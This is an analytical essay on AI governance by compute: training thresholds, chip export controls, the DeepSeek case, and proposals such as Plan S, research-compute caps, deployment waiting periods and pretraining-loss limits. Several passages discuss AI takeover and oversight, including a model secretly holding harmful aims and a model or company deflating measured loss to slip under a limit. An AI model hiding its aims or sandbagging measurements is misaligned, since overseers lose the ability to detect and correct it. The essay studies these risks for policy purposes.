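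Inference compute is a bigger gap, because these laws don't count it at all. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a model below a training threshold could match one above it by using more compute for each answer. But giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference compute might achieve little, because the model couldn't use most of it well until researchers found better ways for it to reason. Still, Ord cites results in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Regulators could try to count inference too, but then the same model might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

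Developers can also build on existing models. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of its pretraining compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so nearly all fine-tuning is exempt. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. To apply that rule, a regulator would have to find out which model the developer had distilled.

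### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 after

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The time depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. The table uses the rate above and two from Cunningham and colleagues, one for frontier training and one for small-scale training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^25 | Years until it becomes 10^23 |
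|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17 |

The small-scale rate may be more relevant for someone trying to stay below a threshold, because some of the largest improvements help only in big runs. Thresholds would then last longer than the usual estimates suggest. Magic's results suggest the opposite, since the run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model used only about a sixtieth of the European threshold.

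A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would cover more and more models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. Regulators might struggle to examine so many, and most would be well behind the best models of the time.

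Regulators therefore have to choose whether the threshold should cover every model above a fixed level of capability or only the leading models, since no single number can keep doing both. To keep covering everything as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023, they would have had to lower the threshold to about 4×10^23 FLOP by 2026, assuming the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Covering only the leading models would have required raising it about 125-fold over the same period, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

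Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a promising alternative. But its value depends on the baseline method and the scale, and developers keep their best methods secret. A regulator can check a count of chips much more easily than effective compute.

### Who gains when methods improve

More efficient methods also help developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the largest developers, gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

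Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 3×10^27 FLOP with today's methods, that efficiency triples every year and that nobody buys more chips. A developer with enough chips for 10^27 FLOP reaches the ability after one year. A rival with 10^26 reaches it after 3.1 years, and a small group with 10^24 after 7.3. When the rival reaches it, the leader can do with 10^27 FLOP what would take 3×10^28 with today's methods, ten times the amount needed for the ability.

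A compute threshold can be useful even if it only delays small groups from gaining a dangerous ability. If it covers the few largest developers, regulators can learn of a new danger about two years before someone with a tenth of the compute can reproduce it. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, for example. The leading developer's more advanced AI might help with the defence, although some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop.

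The argument holds only if the leader has access to every important improvement, so it fails if a small group finds a much better method and keeps it secret. It is stronger if the most valuable methods work best in large runs, because those methods help the leader most.

### The test case of DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones. R1 followed in January 2025 and did about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about two months on 2,048 H800 chips and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. Investors took this as a sign that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

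DeepSeek had not got around a ban on its chips, though many people concluded that export controls had failed. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell it legally in China until late 2023. DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips before the controls began. The $5.6 million figure also left out the cost of earlier research and failed experiments.

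V3's efficiency was also close to what the general trend would predict. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, 21 months later. With threefold yearly efficiency gains, matching GPT-4 should by then have taken about a seventh of its compute. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but not by enough to make chips unimportant. Pilz, Heim and Brown had described this access effect a year earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

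DeepSeek is a harder case for training thresholds. Training V3 took a third of the compute set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one, and R1's extra training added little. Magic's comparison implies that pretraining the much newer V4 Pro took about 8×10^24 FLOP, still just below the European threshold, although later training might push the total over it. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so a developer in Europe or America can start from one without doing the large training run that these laws cover.

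A rough calculation suggests how long chip controls could delay Chinese developers. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If Chinese developers got no new chips and relied on threefold yearly gains in efficiency, they would need 1.8 years to make up a factor of seven. If their supply of chips also tripled every year, they would need about 11 months. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. This is consistent with chips mattering, but export controls are only one reason for the difference in supply, and smuggling, renting and distillation may have shortened the delay.

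### How long such rules can work

Thresholds and chip controls could work for a long time if superintelligence takes very large amounts of compute. Suppose it takes 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, so that the first developers to build it would be far above every threshold in force. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, it would take 8.4 years before anyone could build it with less than 10^26 FLOP. Chip controls would also keep most countries from competing to build it. The main weakness would be that regulators have too many ordinary models to examine, which they could fix by raising the thresholds.

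If existing chips are enough once AI does the research, thresholds would still cover the company that trains the first good automated researcher, but they might be of little use afterwards, because the company would then improve its models with experiments and inference, which the laws don't count. If software progress became ten times as fast, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold every two and a half months. When the Commission changes the European threshold, the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, so a new threshold could be badly out of date before it took effect. California asks large developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, by default every three months. That is more useful here than a threshold, but three months could then bring as much progress as two and a half years do at today's pace.

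Export controls would matter most before such an acceleration began. They would affect who had enough chips to run millions of AI researchers, and a country with a seventh of the compute might fall far behind in a few months. The controls wouldn't slow a company that already had its chips.

On Byrnes's view, no existing threshold would cover the dangerous system. He guesses that training it could take 2×10^22 FLOP, which is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the American one. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November rule could train it in about 11 hours. Controls on gaming cards would come too late, because people around the world already own them. If Greenblatt is right that the first version would be much less efficient, training it might take 2×10^25 FLOP. European regulators would then be notified, but California's and New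 York's laws still wouldn't apply.

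## Proposals to slow or stop superintelligence by limiting compute

Current laws generally let a developer train a model of any size if it reports on the risks and, in Europe, reduces them. Some researchers and company leaders want to limit compute, either to prevent superintelligence or to slow progress until people know how to control it. The idea gained support inside the industry during 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

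The proposals range from a worldwide ban to a short delay at one company, and they rely on different views of how much compute superintelligence needs.

### Treaties on chips, training and research

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strictest well-known proposal in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so they want countries to ban it jointly. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 unless an international authority monitors them. They set the limit low because nobody knows how little compute would be dangerous. They would also outlaw publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods, and they want countries to be ready to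 destroy an illegal data centre by force if diplomacy fails.

Four MIRI researchers, Aaron Scher and colleagues, turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which other writers often call Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would

- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP;
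- allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring;
- make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site;
- ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing AI. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It also equals the computation a human brain performs during childhood, as estimated from Carlsmith's central figure. Someone who learned to train a machine as efficiently as a brain learns could therefore reach human level within the limit, and only the restrictions on research would prevent it.

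Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, would allow much more computing power. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) starts from the premise that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful general AI, which would make chips a good point of control, much like enriched uranium. *Keep the Future Human*, the longer essay that contains this chapter, proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one.

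The chips themselves could help enforce the caps because, unlike uranium, they can monitor how they are used. Many phones already have hardware that blocks unapproved operating systems. AI chips could similarly work only in certain places, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation unless an authority renews their permission.

The training cap is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would stop developers close to where they are now. The running cap would allow a million copies of a model with 10^12 parameters to work together, each writing 50 tokens a second. If existing chips are enough to reach superintelligence once AI does the research, a million copies might well find methods that make the training cap too high to prevent it. Aguirre's caps are safest if superintelligence needs far more than 10^27 FLOP and methods improve slowly.

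The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) also relies on an international agreement, but one that controls when developers may build AI above particular levels of ability. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the group's Eli Lifland proposes that American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a deal like Plan A or Plan S. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would let American companies resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

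Lifland's reason is that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Neither position depends much on the exact compute requirement, but a deal is easier to reach if dangerous projects need giant data centres, because each country could then check that the other was keeping to it.

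### Caps on the share of compute that goes to research

A government could also start by restricting companies in its own country. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A less drastic rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors wouldn't have to decide which projects count as safety research.

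The third option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is to limit existential risk directly, as judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues give a limit of 1% a month as an example, which would still allow a company to run a risk of about 11% over a year.

In November, two members of the same group proposed a version that companies could adopt themselves (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of computing power that goes to each purpose. An independent auditor would check the figures. The company would then limit the share used for capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, experiments on methods and data, and running AI agents that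 do either. In their example, a company cuts this share from about two-thirds to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They think governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

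The cap would slow research without stopping it. If capabilities research starts at 64% of a company's compute, a 15% cap reduces it about 4.3-fold. But the cap limits a share, so the amount it allows grows with the company. If the company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute is back to its original level after

log 4.3 / log 2.5 ≈ 1.6 years

This proposal fits the view that existing chips are enough for superintelligence once AI does the research. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, cutting only experiment compute by a factor of 4.3 would roughly halve the rate of progress. Once AI agents do nearly all the research, they run on the same restricted chips, so the cap would also cut labour by a factor of 4.3 and make progress 4.3 times slower. The cap would therefore slow progress most when AI does the research, which is the situation that worries its supporters.

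Auditors would have to catch companies that hide computing or label capabilities research as something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, including descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't advance capabilities. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using its full 15% allowance for capabilities research might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much, which would make the cap weaker but still useful.

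A California bill, SB 27, would make a cap compulsory. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers would also have to wait before using a new model to automate research. The AI Futures Project supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors. A state senator introduced it in December 2026, and the legislature has not yet voted on it.

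Limits in one country might let another catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) argues that the United States can go slower without losing its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI compute as China rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI improves, more chips mean more AI researchers, experiments and workers, so the United States could speed up again if it had to. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to steal. The argument's strength depends on how much research progress relies on chips. If a small team could find a much better algorithm, having nine times the chips might be worth very little.

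### Why some delays gain more time than others

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

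Forecasters have estimated how much time some of these measures would gain:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | About a year |
| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
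| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (median) |

The first and last estimates come from the AI Futures Project. The other two come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of the step from automated research to superintelligence. The estimates concern different milestones and share many assumptions, so the large differences between them are more informative than the exact numbers.

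The six-week delay gains so little mainly because it affects only one run. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the run can use six more weeks of improvements when it starts. The idle chips can run experiments in the meantime, and other companies aren't waiting. The 15% cap would reduce the compute for every experiment, training run and AI researcher for as long as it lasted. But Anthropic delayed the run to improve its security and alignment work, and six weeks might be useful for that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early.

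A waiting period falls between the other proposals. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, so a single wait slows research very little. But the wait applies to every new model, and each slower generation delays the next. That is presumably why a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a long waiting period also keeps the newest AIs away from the work of building their successors. If a new model secretly had harmful aims, people would have more time to discover them before it could influence the next one. No company would have to reveal its methods for either rule, but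 auditors would need to see what its AI agents were doing.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't weaken as methods improve, the way a limit on chips or FLOP does, because better methods lower the loss, as more chips do. When OpenAI published its losses in November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning to see what it intends.

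The first limit could matter soon. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured, it would take under five months for loss to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Cotra called loss a natural measure for many kinds of limit.

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool. But he objects that loss leaves out some abilities, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore make developers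 rely more on a stage of training that is harder to keep safe.

Small changes in measured loss could undermine a limit. A model that gave every correct token 8% less probability than it was able to would have a loss of about 0.76 instead of 0.68. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice that, but it could be hard to say what counts as cheating if a company started training its models to do something other than predict the next token.

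Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss of 0.63 per token instead of 0.76. Measuring the loss per character would remove most of this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

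The larger question is how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected their losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted the formula

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year (the constant c), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So about 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

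The limit might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and chips into other parts of AI development. It might slow progress more if reinforcement learning soon stopped helping without a better pretrained model to start from. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think existing pretrained models may be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

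Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable outside body judges whether companies comply. They rank it below other ways of slowing progress, but expect that companies could correct its weaknesses once they had agreed on any standard. Their view seems right for language models, but the limit wouldn't apply to Byrnes's kind of AI, because a brain-like system that doesn't learn by predicting text has no pretraining loss.

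### What happens when a limit ends

Progress may jump when a limit ends, because developers can have chips, methods or finished models that the limit kept them from using. AI researchers call this an overhang. Nearly every proposal creates one. A limit on loss leaves unused methods, a waiting period leaves unused models, and a cap on research leaves chips that a company can quickly move back to research. A company that raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 64% would have 4.3 times as much research compute within days.

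In a hypothetical example, effective compute grows ninefold a year until governments forbid any increase in the effective compute of training runs for two years. If research and chip production continue during the ban, developers might need only six months afterwards to catch up to where they would have been. The table shows how many years a developer would take to reach each of three compute requirements.

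| Effective compute needed, compared with today | No limit | Two-year freeze on training only | Two-year freeze on training, research and chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 50 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

The freeze on training delays the nearest ability by 14 months but does not delay the most distant one. Progress is five times as fast as normal during the six months of catching up, which leaves people less time to respond to each new ability. Critics of a pause worry about this kind of outcome. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. He prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen, though he says nobody has yet settled what these would look like in practice.

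The example is deliberately pessimistic about the freeze on training. Without better models to help them, researchers would find improvements more slowly, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger runs. Governments could also lift the limit in steps. If they allowed effective compute to grow ninefold a year after the freeze, as it did before, every date in the second column would be two years later than without a limit. This would require continued enforcement, though, and a company or country that left the agreement could use the whole overhang at once.

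Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress after it ends does more damage than the delay prevents. That depends on how people use the delay. Two years might be enough to secure important software or develop better ways to monitor AI. If nobody used the time, the jump in progress when the limit ended could easily make things worse.

Stolen methods could also let a rival outside the agreement make the jump first. Larsen and colleagues would therefore much prefer a limit on loss that also restricted research on pretraining methods. The last column of the table shows why the strictest proposals restrict research and chips as well as training. These proposals are more burdensome, but they leave far fewer methods and chips ready to be used.

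### If a gaming PC is enough

Every limit on chips depends on authorities being able to find the computers that could train or run a superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, and that training it from scratch takes little more computing power, no such limit can work for long after someone discovers how to build one. People around the world already own suitable computers, and any of them could run the AI with a copy of the software.

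Even the strictest proposals would leave people enough chips to train a superintelligence if Byrnes's estimate of 2×10^22 FLOP is right. Plan S would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered, and a cluster of that size could do the training in about three weeks at a third of its peak speed. The eight GPUs that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow could do it in about six weeks. Plan S requires monitoring for a run of that size, but inspectors couldn't monitor a cluster they didn't know about. Governments could put controls into new gaming cards, but existing cards would keep working without them for years.

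One response is to restrict research so that nobody finds the method. The next table shows how much this could matter if people start from less efficient methods than Byrnes expects. It gives the number of years until a compute requirement falls to about 3.4×10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a year at a third of their peak speed.

| Training compute needed with today's methods (FLOP) | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 1.1-fold a year |
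|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 14 | 37 | 156 |
| 10^27 | 7.3 | 20 | 84 |
| 2×10^25 | 3.7 | 10 | 43 |
| 2×10^22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If methods kept improving threefold a year, a small hidden cluster could build superintelligence in 14 years, even if doing so today would require 10^30 FLOP. Restricting research could therefore prolong an agreement far more than lowering the chip limit. At that rate, cutting the limit from 16 H100s to eight would add only about eight months.

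On the small-computer view, the arrival of superintelligence depends mainly on someone having the crucial idea. If restrictions on research reduced the chance of that from 5% a year to 1%, the median wait would rise from 13.5 years to 69, but there would still be a 26% chance of a discovery within 30 years. Enforcing such restrictions would be far harder than counting chips. Officials might not recognise early work on toy models as dangerous, and much of the neuroscience that could inspire it is already public. A ban broad enough to cover all the relevant research could stop much harmless science. A narrower ban on publishing and funding the work would be easier to enforce, and might lower the chance of a discovery considerably because fewer people would be building on each other's results.

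Discovering an efficient algorithm may also take much more compute than Byrnes thinks. Plan S would permit the training run for Magic's efficient model under monitoring. But Magic found the recipe partly by training two earlier full-scale models, which together took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, so at least one of those runs must have exceeded the plan's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A limit on training can therefore keep developers from finding an efficient method that they would be allowed to use. However, Magic was improving a language model, and Byrnes could answer that someone looking for a different kind of algorithm would not need such large experiments.

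Another reply is that large systems would keep their advantage. If a superintelligence can run on one PC, a data centre using the same method could run many copies, or something stronger, to find and contain the small one. This helps only if the data centre's owner gets the method in time and has a superintelligence it can trust. The reply is also hard to combine with a treaty that bans superintelligence everywhere, since the authorities would then have no comparable defence. It is more useful to supporters of a slower race in which a few monitored developers stay ahead, although they too would be at risk if attack were much easier than defence.

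Byrnes's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary limit. A cap that slows language models for a year would still do so if some undiscovered algorithm needed only a gaming PC, and anyone who thinks both routes are possible may want to slow the one that people are already taking. But if Byrnes is right that language models will never reach superintelligence, slowing them would not delay it. It could even arrive sooner if frustrated researchers turned to other kinds of AI that the rules didn't cover.
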